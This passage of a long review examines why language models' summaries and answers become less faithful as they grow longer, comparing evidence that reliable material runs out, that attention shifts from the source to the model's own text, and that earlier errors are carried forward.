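In biographies, more than half of the decline came between 100 and 200 words, where precision dropped to 92.2%. If each longer text had kept the shorter one's claims and added new ones, the second hundred words would have been about 90% accurate and the next three hundred about 89%. On that assumption, accuracy fell and then stayed nearly level, with no sign that the model was close to running out of reliable material.

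The checker may also account for some of the fall. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of 786 claims. Longer texts probably contain more obscure facts, which are harder to confirm in an encyclopedia or with a single search, so some true claims could be counted as errors.

#### One topic or several

Accuracy could fall with length for several reasons, so Zhao and colleagues kept the length of each reply the same and changed how much the model had to write about one topic. In the single-topic setting, GPT-4o wrote one 400-word reply about a person's early life and another about the same person's career. In the several-topic setting, each 400-word reply gave 200 words to each topic, with early life first in one reply and career first in the other.

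Both settings produced 400 words in total on each topic. But in the several-topic setting, the model never had to write more than 200 words about a topic in one reply, and the second reply could reuse the facts from the first. If reliable material runs out topic by topic, the single-topic texts should contain more errors.

For all three pairs of topics that Zhao and colleagues tried, precision was higher when replies covered several topics than when they covered one. For early life and career, it was 86.0% in the single-topic setting and 88.3% in the several-topic setting; for early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Since the replies were equally long, length alone cannot explain the gap. In separate tests, early errors and a longer preceding text had little effect, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that exhaustion of reliable material is the main reason precision falls with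 length.

That conclusion concerns the fall, but most of the errors need another explanation, since halving the depth removed only about a sixth of them. The experiment also used a single model, and Zhao and colleagues could not inspect its knowledge directly, so they inferred it from what the model wrote.

One of their examples supports this view less clearly than the averages do. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of an Indian judge, Nisar Ahmad Kakru, wrongly stated that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, while the 100-word version dated his term from February 2010. The longer version gave a different date for a fact already in the shorter one, rather than adding a new fact that was wrong. It also has more padding, such as a sentence about his commitment to fairness and the respect of his peers, and this fits the idea of exhaustion better.

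#### Earlier findings on the order of errors

Older models showed a stronger form of the same pattern. Spataru and colleagues tested their drift score on biographies of 500 people, written by Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023. The biographies averaged about 44 claims each. Their average score was 0.78, so most correct claims came before most incorrect ones. Six other models, including GPT-4, scored between 0.77 and 0.79.

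The change often came early. In 37% of Llama 2's biographies, the drift point fell within the first tenth of the claims, and fewer than 7% of the texts had ten correct claims before the first wrong one. Sometimes the model gave a correct occupation and then made up details of the person's career. In other texts it kept repeating similar statements, as one might also expect from a model with nothing left to add.

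The results also depended on how well known the person was. Texts about the least known people fell into two groups. Some began with a few correct claims and then went wrong, as expected if reliable material runs out. Others mixed right and wrong claims from the start, which looks more like hazy knowledge.

Spataru and colleagues also found no correlation between the length of a text and the relative position of its drift point. If a model knew a fixed number of facts about each person, longer texts should drift after a smaller share of their claims. The result counts against a simple version of the view that reliable material runs out, although the models may have written more about people they knew more about, which would hide the effect.

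### What changes when the model has a source

A model working from memory can move gradually from facts that appeared often in its training data to facts that appeared only once or twice, and then to guesses. All 40 facts in the bus report, by contrast, are in the context, so in principle a model could state the fortieth as accurately as the first. A model with a source should therefore run out of reliable material later than one without, but its accuracy should then fall more sharply.

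The standard also changes, because Zhao and colleagues measured factuality, and the Tallinn claim would have passed their test. A model that uses sound general knowledge when the source runs out can maintain its factual precision while its faithfulness drops. The modest drops in factual precision in the biographies are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect in summaries.

#### Concise, neutral and verbose answers

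Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *RETRIEVAL AUGMENTED GENERATION COMPOSITIONALITY*, tested how length affects answers to questions about supplied passages. The measure of faithfulness is the same as for summaries, although the task is different. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered each of 50 questions three times from the same passages, once when asked for a short sentence, once when asked simply for an answer based on the passages, and once when asked for a detailed answer with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers.

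| Instruction | Average length (tokens) | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Verbose | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The verbose answers were four times as long as the neutral ones and much less faithful. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, the verbose answers contained about three times as many supported claims and about ten times as many unsupported ones.

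Levy and colleagues then adjusted the scores statistically for length, and the order reversed. They conclude that verbose answers are better grounded for the amount they say, and that concise answers score higher only because they make fewer claims. This is hard to accept as it stands, because faithfulness is the share of claims that the source supports, and making fewer claims does not in itself raise that share. The instructions also largely determined how long the answers were, so adjusting for length removes much of the instructions' effect. Someone who asks for more detail receives the longer answer, so the unadjusted scores are the relevant ones.

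The more detailed results fit well with the view that reliable material runs out. Length had almost no correlation with faithfulness among the concise and neutral answers (about −0.06), but among the verbose answers, the longer ones were clearly less faithful (−0.46). Extra length seems to reduce faithfulness little until an answer has used what the passages offer. Faithfulness also fell most on questions from SQuAD v2, where verbose answers averaged 0.54. The expected answer to these questions is usually a short phrase from one passage, which leaves little more to add, and some of the questions have no answer in the passage.

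Length is not the only influence, though. In another test, Levy and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for a one-sentence answer with one that asked for a supporting passage for each claim and told the model to say if the passages were insufficient. The second prompt produced longer answers, but for one of their systems those answers scored higher, at 0.77 compared with 0.61.

#### Summaries with a word limit

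If longer texts are less faithful, a strict word limit should make summaries more faithful. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarise 100 Arabic articles, first at any length and then in no more than 50 words. Five judge models checked each summary for accuracy and rejected 7.20% of those without a limit and 5.04% of those with one, a relative reduction of about 30%.

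Six models wrote summaries without the limit, and five of them also wrote summaries with it. For those five, the average fell from 7.28% to 5.04% with the limit, and all five improved.

The entire improvement came from one judge, which weakens the result. Llama-70B rejected 13.4% of the five models' summaries written without a length limit, but only 2.2% of the short ones. The other four judges rejected an average of 5.75% in both conditions. Either Llama-70B detected errors that the others missed, or it rejected more of the long summaries for some other reason.

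Acting as a judge, Jais-70B rejected 15.67% of summaries without the limit and 18.2% with it. Alotaibi and colleagues also describe this rise as Jais-70B itself getting worse under the limit, and cite it as evidence that the limit does more than reduce the number of opportunities for error. But Jais-70B wrote no summaries under the limit, and its rejection rate for the same five models barely changed, from 17.8% to 18.2%.

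Even a solid improvement would not have been clear evidence that reliable material runs out, because the judges gave one verdict for each summary and a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. If 1% of claims were wrong regardless of summary length, about 5% of summaries with five claims would contain an error, compared with about 10% of those with ten.

### Expanding a summary without the original

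Reliable material runs out soonest when the model has no access to the source. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gave models a human-written summary about a fifth as long as the original document and asked them to expand it to full length without seeing the original. A chatbot is in a similar position once the document has dropped out of its context. If only the first bus summary remained, with its 8 claims, that text could support at most 13% of the claims in a new 60-claim version.

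Human raters gave GPT-4o mini's expansions an average of 6.4 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for its longest summaries. Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.5 for expansions and 6.3 for summaries. These scores are poor evidence of drift because the raters did not check the added details against the original. They judged whether an expansion covered the main ideas of the summary and whether it was coherent, detailed, creative and interesting. The two sets of scores also covered different collections of documents.

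Costa-jussà and colleagues had people rate expansions only of stories, television scripts and journal articles. They left out subjects dense with facts because they expected the models to invent some of the facts. Users may want invention in a story, but they are trying to avoid it in a council report.

### Cases where longer answers do well

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* measured how often a claim from the source, once included in a summary of one length, stayed in every longer one. Newer and larger models kept claims more consistently than weaker ones, and their longer summaries covered more of the source. This seems to conflict with the idea that longer summaries go wrong because reliable material runs out.

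The two findings are compatible. The study tracked claims taken from the source and did not count unsupported additions, so a summary could gain ten real facts and five invented ones and still look orderly. Its longest summaries were only 200 words, shorter than the average document in every collection. The result shows that a strong model can keep adding real content while there is plenty left, but not what happens once it runs low. The models also tended to write less than the requested length, which is one harmless way to deal with a shortage of material.

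Asking a model for brief answers can even make them less accurate. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the models it tested more likely to give false answers. In the worst case, resistance to hallucination fell by 20%, as Dora reported in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (2025).

Those tests gave the models no document to summarise. Some questions contained a false premise, such as one about an agreement between France and Italy that does not exist. Others tested debunking. *Phare* (2025), the paper on Giskard's test collection, defines this as resisting or refuting false claims such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Dora suggests that a good rebuttal takes more space, because a model can go along with a false premise in one sentence but needs several to explain what is wrong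 with it.

In such tasks the accurate answer is the longer one. A summary of the bus report, however, needs no rebuttal, and every extra claim has to come from the same 40 facts. Still, a summary can be too short to be accurate. The report supports the statement that evening trips rose by more than a third, but a summary that has no room to mention the slight fall in December may give a more favorable impression than the report does. The concise answers in Levy and colleagues' test were also slightly less faithful than the neutral ones, but the test had only 50 questions, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

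## The view that attention moves from the source to the summary

A shortage of material cannot explain the four unsupported claims in the third bus summary. The model may instead draw less on the report as its own text grows, and so fill in details it could have looked up.

### How the balance shifts

A language model computes attention in many small units called heads. For each new token, every head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then outputs a blend of information from those tokens, in proportion to their weights. Because the total is fixed, any weight on the model's own sentences leaves less for the source. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) writes a head's output as a sum of two parts, one from the source and one from the model's own text. It attributes unsupported claims to cases where the source's part is small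 and the model uses knowledge from training instead.

The simplest case is a head that spreads its weight equally. If the source has *P* tokens and the model has written *t* tokens since:

share of attention on the source = *P* ÷ (*P* + *t*)

The bus report has about 7,700 tokens at OpenAI's rate of tokens per page. If each claim takes 20 tokens, the first three summaries add 1,080 tokens and the fourth adds 1,200. The report would then make up 88% of the tokens in context when the model starts the fourth version and 77% when it finishes. The drop is modest because the report is much longer than its summaries.

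Short texts, such as a one-line instruction, lose their share of attention much faster than long ones, such as a twelve-page report. *LaPA²* (2025) tested models that generate text on a given topic or with a given sentiment, guided by a short fixed prefix. Attention to the prefix fell almost exactly as the formula predicts. When texts with a set sentiment grew from 256 to 512 tokens, the relevance score of their second half dropped from 92% to 75%, while that of the first half barely changed. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) illustrates the same problem in conversation with a chatbot that is told to begin every reply with the letter "o" but does so once and then stops.

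Real attention heads do not spread their weight equally, and a large weight does not always mean that a lot of information gets through. Many trained models put a lot of weight on the first token, which tells them little. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured a prompt's influence more directly by placing two different prompts before the same human-written text. Any difference between the model's internal states along that text had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, this difference shrank by about a third each time the distance from the prompt doubled. The prompts in the main tests were only about 30 tokens long, and the largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows that a text can lose influence while it is still in the context, but not how much influence a source of several thousand tokens would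 lose.

### Where errors fall in long summaries

Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence on summaries. The four main models they tested, all released in 2024 or 2025, summarised Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on articles of 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, and on research papers, biomedical papers and government reports. Each model wrote a standard summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one of up to 30% of the source's length, which meant 1,600 to 2,000 words for the longest articles in the main test.

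The models often wrote less than they were asked to. For 7,000-token articles, the prompt set a minimum of 1,400 words, but Llama's long summaries averaged 834 words and Qwen's 751. Yang and colleagues excluded outputs that repeated whole sentences or paragraphs.

The table gives results for long summaries of Wikipedia articles, averaged over the eight source lengths. Sensitivity is again how many percentage points the last fifth scores below the rest. The last column gives the average sensitivity Yang and colleagues found with a second checker, an entailment model.

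| Model | First fifth | Last fifth | Sensitivity (MiniCheck) | Sensitivity (second checker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.83 | 0.76 | 4.75 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 4.75 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.5 | 4.5 |

Size made little difference within a family: Llama 3.1 70B had a sensitivity of 5.25, and Gemma 3 4B matched the larger Gemma. Nor did Llama 8B do much worse on the 16,000-token articles, at 5.25. (For 12,000 tokens the paper prints a sensitivity of 9.5, but the five scores beside it give 3.0.)

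In the human check of Llama's claims, the five parts of the long summaries of 8,000-token articles scored, in order, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.79 and 0.65. Llama's long summaries of the other three kinds of document also tended to get worse towards the end. Its standard summaries showed this pattern less consistently, and for biomedical papers, the last fifth was better than the rest more often than it was worse.

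Qwen is the exception, but the extent depends on the checker. On MiniCheck, the scores for Qwen's summaries often dipped in the middle and recovered. On the entailment model, they declined at seven of the eight source lengths, though by less on average than the scores for the other three models. So Qwen probably declines less than the others, but saying that it doesn't decline would be too strong.

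#### A gradual slope or a bad ending

A steady shift of attention away from the source should lower faithfulness steadily, so it does not by itself explain the sharp drop in the last part of Llama's summaries. Averaged over all eight source lengths, the human faithfulness scores for the five parts are 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.70. Faithfulness falls by 7 points over the first four parts and then by 14 points between the fourth and fifth. For 1,000-token articles, the first four parts scored between 0.87 and 0.92, and the last scored 0.68.

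Results for standard summaries support the same conclusion. A 200-word summary is roughly 270 tokens. If the model attended equally to every token, a 1,000-token source would still receive 79% of the attention weight at the end of the summary, and an 8,000-token source would receive 97%. The decline should therefore be larger for the shorter source, but Yang and colleagues found that it was about the same for both.

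Part of the final drop may come from how models tend to end summaries. The prompt asked for an "accurate and engaging summary", and Yang and colleagues print one of a Wikipedia article about a Spanish tennis player. Its first sentence, which gives her name, profession, and date and place of birth, scores 0.92. The last sentence, which praises her "unique blend" of qualities and calls her an inspiration to other players, scores 0.47. A model could end any profile with a sentence like that, however closely it was attending to the article.

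Yang and colleagues asked whether all summaries become less faithful towards the end, perhaps because the important facts come first. They compared Llama's summaries of news articles with longer ones written by people. The faithfulness scores of Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 in the last part, while those of the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, so the decline is probably not inherent to summarising. But the human summaries were lists of bullet points, which don't need a rousing last line, so the comparison cannot rule out that the decline comes from a habit of ending on one.

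### Testing the link with attention

Yang and colleagues looked for a cause by measuring attention in Llama, whose summaries declined, and Qwen, whose summaries did not decline on the study's main measure. They cut the source and summary into 100-token blocks and averaged the attention weights between each block and the summary's first, middle and last sentences. In Llama, the last sentence had nearly three times as much attention as the other two. In Qwen, all three had similar amounts. Yang and colleagues conclude that more attention to the model's own text goes with a higher risk of unsupported claims.

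This is a correlation across two models, which also differ in their training, their design and the length of their summaries. Some shift is unavoidable, because the first sentence of a summary has almost no earlier summary text to attend to.

#### The sliding window

Yang and colleagues attribute Qwen's steadiness to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. They set Qwen's window to 16,000 tokens and compared its summaries with and without this limit. Removing the window raised sensitivity in 12 of 16 combinations of source and summary length and left it unchanged in the other four. Average sensitivity rose from −0.6 to 2.5 points.

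But the window should not have cut off any text. An 8,000-token source and a summary 30% as long total about 10,400 tokens, more than 5,000 below the window's limit. When all the text fits inside the window, windowed attention is the same calculation as full attention.

Even a window short enough to have an effect would be an odd remedy, because the source comes first in the context. As the summary grows, the window drops the source and keeps the model's own sentences. Yang and colleagues left Gemma's window at its default of 1,024 tokens, and its summaries still declined. A window of that length would exclude most of a long article from any layer that used it.

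Something else must have differed between the two Qwen conditions. Different software for computing attention can round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token can change the rest of a summary. But rounding should raise sensitivity about as often as it lowers it, and all 12 changes were increases. Another setting may have changed along with the window, or the two conditions may have kept different summaries after the repetitive ones were removed. The paper does not show which explanation is correct, so the comparison is poor evidence about attention.

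Another result in the same paper fits poorly with the attention view. One remedy Yang and colleagues tried, which gives the source more influence over the choice of each word, raised the scores of the first four parts but left the last at 0.64.

#### Longer text before the same passage

Zhao and colleagues tested how earlier text affects later text by having GPT-4o write biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early life or personal life and varied from about 100 to 500 words. They scored only the second, which was always 200 words about the person's career.

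The length of the first section made almost no difference to precision. After 100 words on early life, 92.50% of the career claims were correct, and after about 400 words, 92.26% were. When personal life came first, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% after about 150 words to 92.79% after about 450.

This result is compatible with the decline in Yang and colleagues' summaries. GPT-4o had no source document, so its own text could not draw attention away from one, and a longer first section does not dilute what a model learned in training. A model summarising the bus report has to retrieve the figures 410 and 560 through attention, so dilution can affect it more.

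The two results would also be consistent if attention played no role. The career section always came last, so any tendency to end with empty praise affected every version equally. The summary result came from comparing endings with everything before them, so such a tendency would show up there.

An experiment that combined the two designs could separate these explanations. A model would receive a long report, write between 100 and 2,000 words about all but one chapter, and then always write 200 words about the remaining chapter. If those last 200 words became less faithful as the earlier text grew, the change would be hard to explain by either the habit of writing closing remarks or a lack of facts about that chapter.

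### A warning from image captions

Image captions are a similar case, because the image stays in the context while the caption grows. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) analysed 1,500 captions by the model LLaVA-1.5. Of the objects mentioned in a caption's first claim, 4% were not in the picture, compared with 18% in the fourth and later claims.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that attention to the image also fell as the caption went on. Overall, real objects received more attention than invented ones, as the attention view predicts. But among objects at the same position in the caption, invented ones usually received at least as much attention as real ones.

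Simple averages can reverse in this way. Suppose every object named early gets an attention weight of 0.30 and every object named late gets 0.10, whether it is real or not. If 80% of the real objects come early but only 30% of the invented ones do, the average is 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Attention then seems to predict errors, even though it depends only on position. Yang and colleagues' comparison of first, middle and last sentences has the same weakness, because it does not compare supported and unsupported claims at the same point in a summary.

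Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, reduced what the model had left to describe. In one test, they cropped each picture to about a third of its area. In another, they supplied two sentences about the picture and asked for other details, much as a user does when asking for more. In both tests, invented objects appeared earlier in the reply. Cropping adds no text to draw attention away from the picture, so the cropping result fits better with the view that reliable material runs out than with the view that attention shifts.

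Attention can also fail without shifting gradually. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that when a translation was disconnected from its source, the attention pattern was abnormal from the first step.

### Detecting and steering unsupported claims from inside the model

If a shift in attention causes unsupported claims, the attention weights should help to identify them. Lookback Lens, a method from 2024, tests this idea closely. For each head, it compares the average attention to the source with the average attention to the newly written text:

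lookback ratio = attention to source ÷ (attention to source + attention to new text)

A simple classifier then learns which heads' ratios go with unsupported claims.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) compared Lookback Lens with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A separate "observer" model processed the source and the summary, and the probe used the observer's internal state at the final full stop. On news summaries, the probe achieved F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99, and Lookback Lens scored 5 to 8 points lower. On short stories whose last sentence contradicted an earlier fact, such as a bald character going for a haircut, the probe scored 0.75 and Lookback Lens 0.48.

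O'Neill and colleagues then traced which parts of the observer produced the probe's signal. The contributions of individual attention heads were close to zero and followed no stable pattern. The signal came mainly from a few feed-forward layers, which process each token's information after attention has gathered it. This is only weak evidence against the attention view, because the observer had not written the summaries. It shows how a model can recognise an unsupported claim, which may have little to do with how another model came to write it. The news test was also artificial, because GPT-4.1 had been instructed to add the false details.

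The same internal signal can change what a model writes. O'Neill and colleagues added it to the state of Gemma 2 2B, or subtracted it, as the model began a short news summary. When they pushed the model hardest towards unsupported content, 86% of the summaries contained some, compared with 35% when they pushed it hardest the other way. But pushing it away from unsupported content also raised the repetition rate to 84%, and a summary that repeats itself has fewer chances to include unsupported content. When they ran the probe on a million passages of general text, the lowest-scoring passages were also repetitive. The signal may therefore partly measure how much new content a text contains. The experiment also never altered the balance of attention between source and summary.

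A monitor from October 2026 gives attention a larger role. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the full pattern of attention between tokens and the probability the model assigned to each word. They trained it on text from five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been tested. They measured how often an unsupported token scored higher than a supported one, which would be 50% by guessing. The monitor averaged 69% across summarising, answering questions and turning data into text. A version without the probabilities reached 66%, and one with only the probabilities reached 64%.

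Attention patterns therefore contain some information about errors, though not much, and the useful heads differ from model to model. For a word the source did not support, the lookback ratio at layer 30, head 13 was near its maximum in Llama 2 7B and close to zero in Mistral 7B. The correlation across all 1,024 pairs of matching heads was 0.04. Lookback Lens, trained on some models and applied to another, scored 51.5%, little better than chance. An average over a whole model, or a comparison of such averages between Llama and Qwen, could easily miss the heads whose attention helps identify errors.

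#### Raising attention to the source

Detection alone cannot show that low attention causes errors. *COMPASS* (Sahay, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence by changing attention while the model writes. When a detector estimated a high risk of an unsupported claim, the system raised the weights on the source in selected attention heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. The rate of unsupported content fell by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

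This is the best evidence here that attention to the source affects faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence about drift. The summarising task required only one sentence, so the model had almost no text of its own to draw attention away from the source. The improvement on that task was also the smallest of all, at 2.8 points. Repeating the experiment with 1,000-word summaries, and scoring each part separately, would show whether extra attention to the source helps most near the end.

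Attention to the source also does not guarantee that the source supports what the model writes. A model can attend closely to the page on Route 4 and still write "Route 9". *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical notes, uses attention to the source as a warning sign and then checks separately whether the source supports each passage.

### Uneven use of the source

A model may also neglect parts of the source from the start. This may be why models missed details from the middle of whole novels. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026) found a similar pattern in bug reports, which are much shorter. The steps for reproducing the bug received the least attention of any section and were also more prone to unsupported content. This is again a correlation, and steps may be harder to restate than a description of what went wrong.

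If the model uses some pages of the source better than others, its summaries could drift from round to round even if the balance of attention between source and summary never changed. The first bus summary would draw on the pages the model uses well. Each request for more detail would then make it rely more on the pages it uses badly.

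## The view that earlier errors are carried forward

The attention view concerns how much a model draws on its own earlier summaries, but the content of those summaries may also matter. Each summary stays in the context with its errors, and when the user asks for more detail, the model may build on those errors along with the rest of the text.

### How one detail grows

In the bus example, version three introduces the first unsupported claims, including that Tallinn has let its residents ride free since 2013. When the user asks for more detail again, that sentence is part of the text to expand. The council's report has no more information about Tallinn, so the model has to rely on training or guesswork. It might explain why Tallinn dropped its fares, name other cities that did the same, and then turn to other things cities manage on their streets. Within a few sentences, the summary could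 move from free buses to parking rules for electric scooters, which the report doesn't cover. If the Tallinn claim had appeared in version two, this drift could have started a round earlier.

Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make new errors, not just repeat old ones, because its earlier errors are in its context. Version four repeats all four of version three's unsupported claims and adds 18 new ones. Some of the new claims, like the one about the scooter, may come directly from an old error. Others, like the mistake about Route 9, are unrelated to any old error, but a context that already contains careless claims may still make them more likely.

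A longer summary will usually contain more errors even if earlier errors don't lead to later ones, but it becomes less faithful only if the error rate rises. Evidence for this view therefore has to show that errors make further errors more likely.

### Conversations of three turns

*HALLUHARD*, a test from February 2026, measures how often models make errors as a conversation continues. It starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three turns. The model being tested sees the whole conversation at each turn and has to cite sources for its factual claims.

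For the legal, research and medical questions, the researchers scored 100 conversations per subject and up to five claims per reply. A judge model looked up each cited source and read the full text where it could. A claim failed if the source did not exist as cited or did not support what the reply attributed to it. Failure rates, averaged over all subjects and turns, ranged from 30% to 85% across models.

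In those three subjects, the rate rose from turn to turn, though the paper shows the rates by turn only as charts. Because the same wrong citations often came back, the researchers suggest that models condition on their own earlier mistakes. For seven models on the research questions, the share of wrong first-turn references that reappeared later ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 (34 of 166). The overall share was about 7% (137 of 1,860).

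Most wrong references did not return, so simple repetition can account for only a small part of the later errors. The count would exclude new claims that depended on an old mistake. A more ordinary explanation is also possible, because each follow-up was a new question rather than a request to expand one answer. Under the instructions, the legal follow-ups had to be specific and build on the discussion without repeating it. In a separate test, the researchers found that models struggle with obscure facts. If the follow-ups became more specialised, the error rate would have risen even after a perfect first answer.

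The programming conversations support this explanation, because their error rate fell from turn to turn. They tended to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or one unusual case, which left the model less room to make things up. The model's earlier mistakes were still in the context, so the change in the questions must have outweighed any harm from those mistakes. The scoring may also have contributed to the fall, because a programming reply failed if it contained even one error of the kinds the judge looked for, and a reply to a narrower question may offer fewer chances for one.

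Asking for more detail about a document keeps the subject the same but pushes the model towards less prominent facts. In that respect, such requests resemble the legal and medical conversations more than the programming ones.

### Running totals with planted mistakes

A better test would hold the questions constant and change only the errors in the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task unrelated to summaries. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the user names a word, and the model adds its number to the running total and replies with the result. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth 17, the right reply is 57. Each update is scored separately, so a model that had wrongly reached 41 would be correct to answer 58.

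The task needs no outside knowledge and no planning, and all but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right. Even so, the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model that was right 99% of the time in every turn would reach that point only after 69 turns:

turns until the chance of a perfect run falls to one half = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 69

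The accuracy of single turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the mistakes were not just piling up at a constant rate.

That fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with prepared ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Because the number of turns was the same in every condition, the errors caused this further drop.

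Errors in the history also reduced the accuracy of larger models. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy dropped as the history got worse. Sinha and colleagues compare this to how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, since a model that is good at continuing a pattern will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

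Reasoning models avoided this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct one. Telling ordinary models to work step by step did not have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before, and the chat format removes the working notes from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without them. They also found that the models' notes did not refer to earlier answers.

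For the other models, keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy, as expected if self-conditioning was causing errors, but it also shortened the context, which could itself explain the improvement. Asking the model to recheck its previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 models in the early turns, but the checking used up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed faster.

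There is less evidence from realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts at three tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. They judged that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. But they searched for cases in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes, and an agent can also do that because it can't find a better action. Without a comparison in which the first mistake was removed, these percentages show only how common the pattern is.

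### Biographies with a false first sentence

Zhao and colleagues, whose biographies provided the main evidence that reliable material runs out, also tested whether errors spread, and they found very little sign of it. They first asked whether errors cluster. For each biography, they listed the claims in order and marked each one 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the marks match the marks *k* places later:

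*r*ₖ = [sum of (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*x*ₜ₊ₖ − *x̄*) for *t* = 1 to *N* − *k*] ÷ [sum of (*x*ₜ − *x̄*)² for *t* = 1 to *N*]

Here *x*ₜ is the mark of claim *t*, *x̄* is the average mark, and *N* is the number of claims. A value of zero means an error gives no information about the claim *k* places later.

For GPT-4o, the correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and close to zero at every greater distance. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.18 for neighbours and then also fell to about zero. If 10% of claims are wrong overall, a correlation of 0.1 means that the next claim is wrong about 19% of the time after an error, compared with 9% after a correct claim. Even this may overstate how far errors spread, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence, and one invented event can yield both a wrong date and a wrong place when a program splits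 the sentence into claims.

However, the method compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so it would barely detect an error in the opening line that made everything after it worse. To test that case, Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a model falsified the first sentence of each biography and GPT-4o continued from either the original or the false version. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943.

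| Share of claims supported | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

After a false start, the second sentence was half a point worse, but the continuation as a whole was slightly better. The continuations were also a little shorter, averaging 58.6 claims instead of 60.4, so they contained about 5.2 wrong claims compared with 5.6. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the false start changed the structure of the text and led the model to leave out some details.

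### What could reconcile the two results

The choice of models does not obviously explain the disagreement, since the correlation was weak for both a small open model and GPT-4o. However, the two experiments differ in the kind of error, the number of errors shown to the model, and what the model was asked to do with them.

One of Zhao and colleagues' biographies shows why the kind of error matters. The radio host Mike Trivisonno worked in Cleveland, but the falsified first sentence put him in Cincinnati. GPT-4o's next sentence placed his long-running show in Cleveland, and the biography ended by calling him one of Cleveland's radio icons. The model had enough knowledge of its own to drop the false city at once, though it didn't point out the contradiction. In the running totals, nothing in the context states the correct total, so the model would have to add up every number again to find it.

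Both situations can occur in a summary. If version three says that Route 9 gained the most passengers, the report still contradicts it, and version four may get the route right. The Tallinn claim contradicts nothing in the report, so no passage would lead the model to correct it. On this reasoning, unsupported additions should survive between rounds more often than contradictions. They were already the more common kind of error in Ding and colleagues' summaries.

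The number of errors differed even more. Zhao and colleagues changed one sentence, making only about one in six of its claims wrong. Sinha and colleagues filled up to 99 turns with mistakes. Before the model writes version four of the bus summary, the context holds 54 of its own claims, 4 of them (7%) unsupported. Before a fifth version, it would hold 114, 26 of them (23%) unsupported. Self-conditioning could therefore be negligible in the early rounds and matter later, but something else would have to start the drift.

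When users make repeated requests, whether errors carry forward may depend mostly on the model's task. A model writing a biography can state a false birthplace and move on to the person's career, but a model keeping a running total has to start from its last answer. A request for more detail allows either approach. The model can go back to the source and look for facts it has not used, or it can expand its last summary sentence by sentence, adding to every earlier claim, including any false ones. The reasoning models seem to have done well because they ignored their earlier answers, so their results are less reassuring when a user asks for a longer version of a summary and wants the model to use it.

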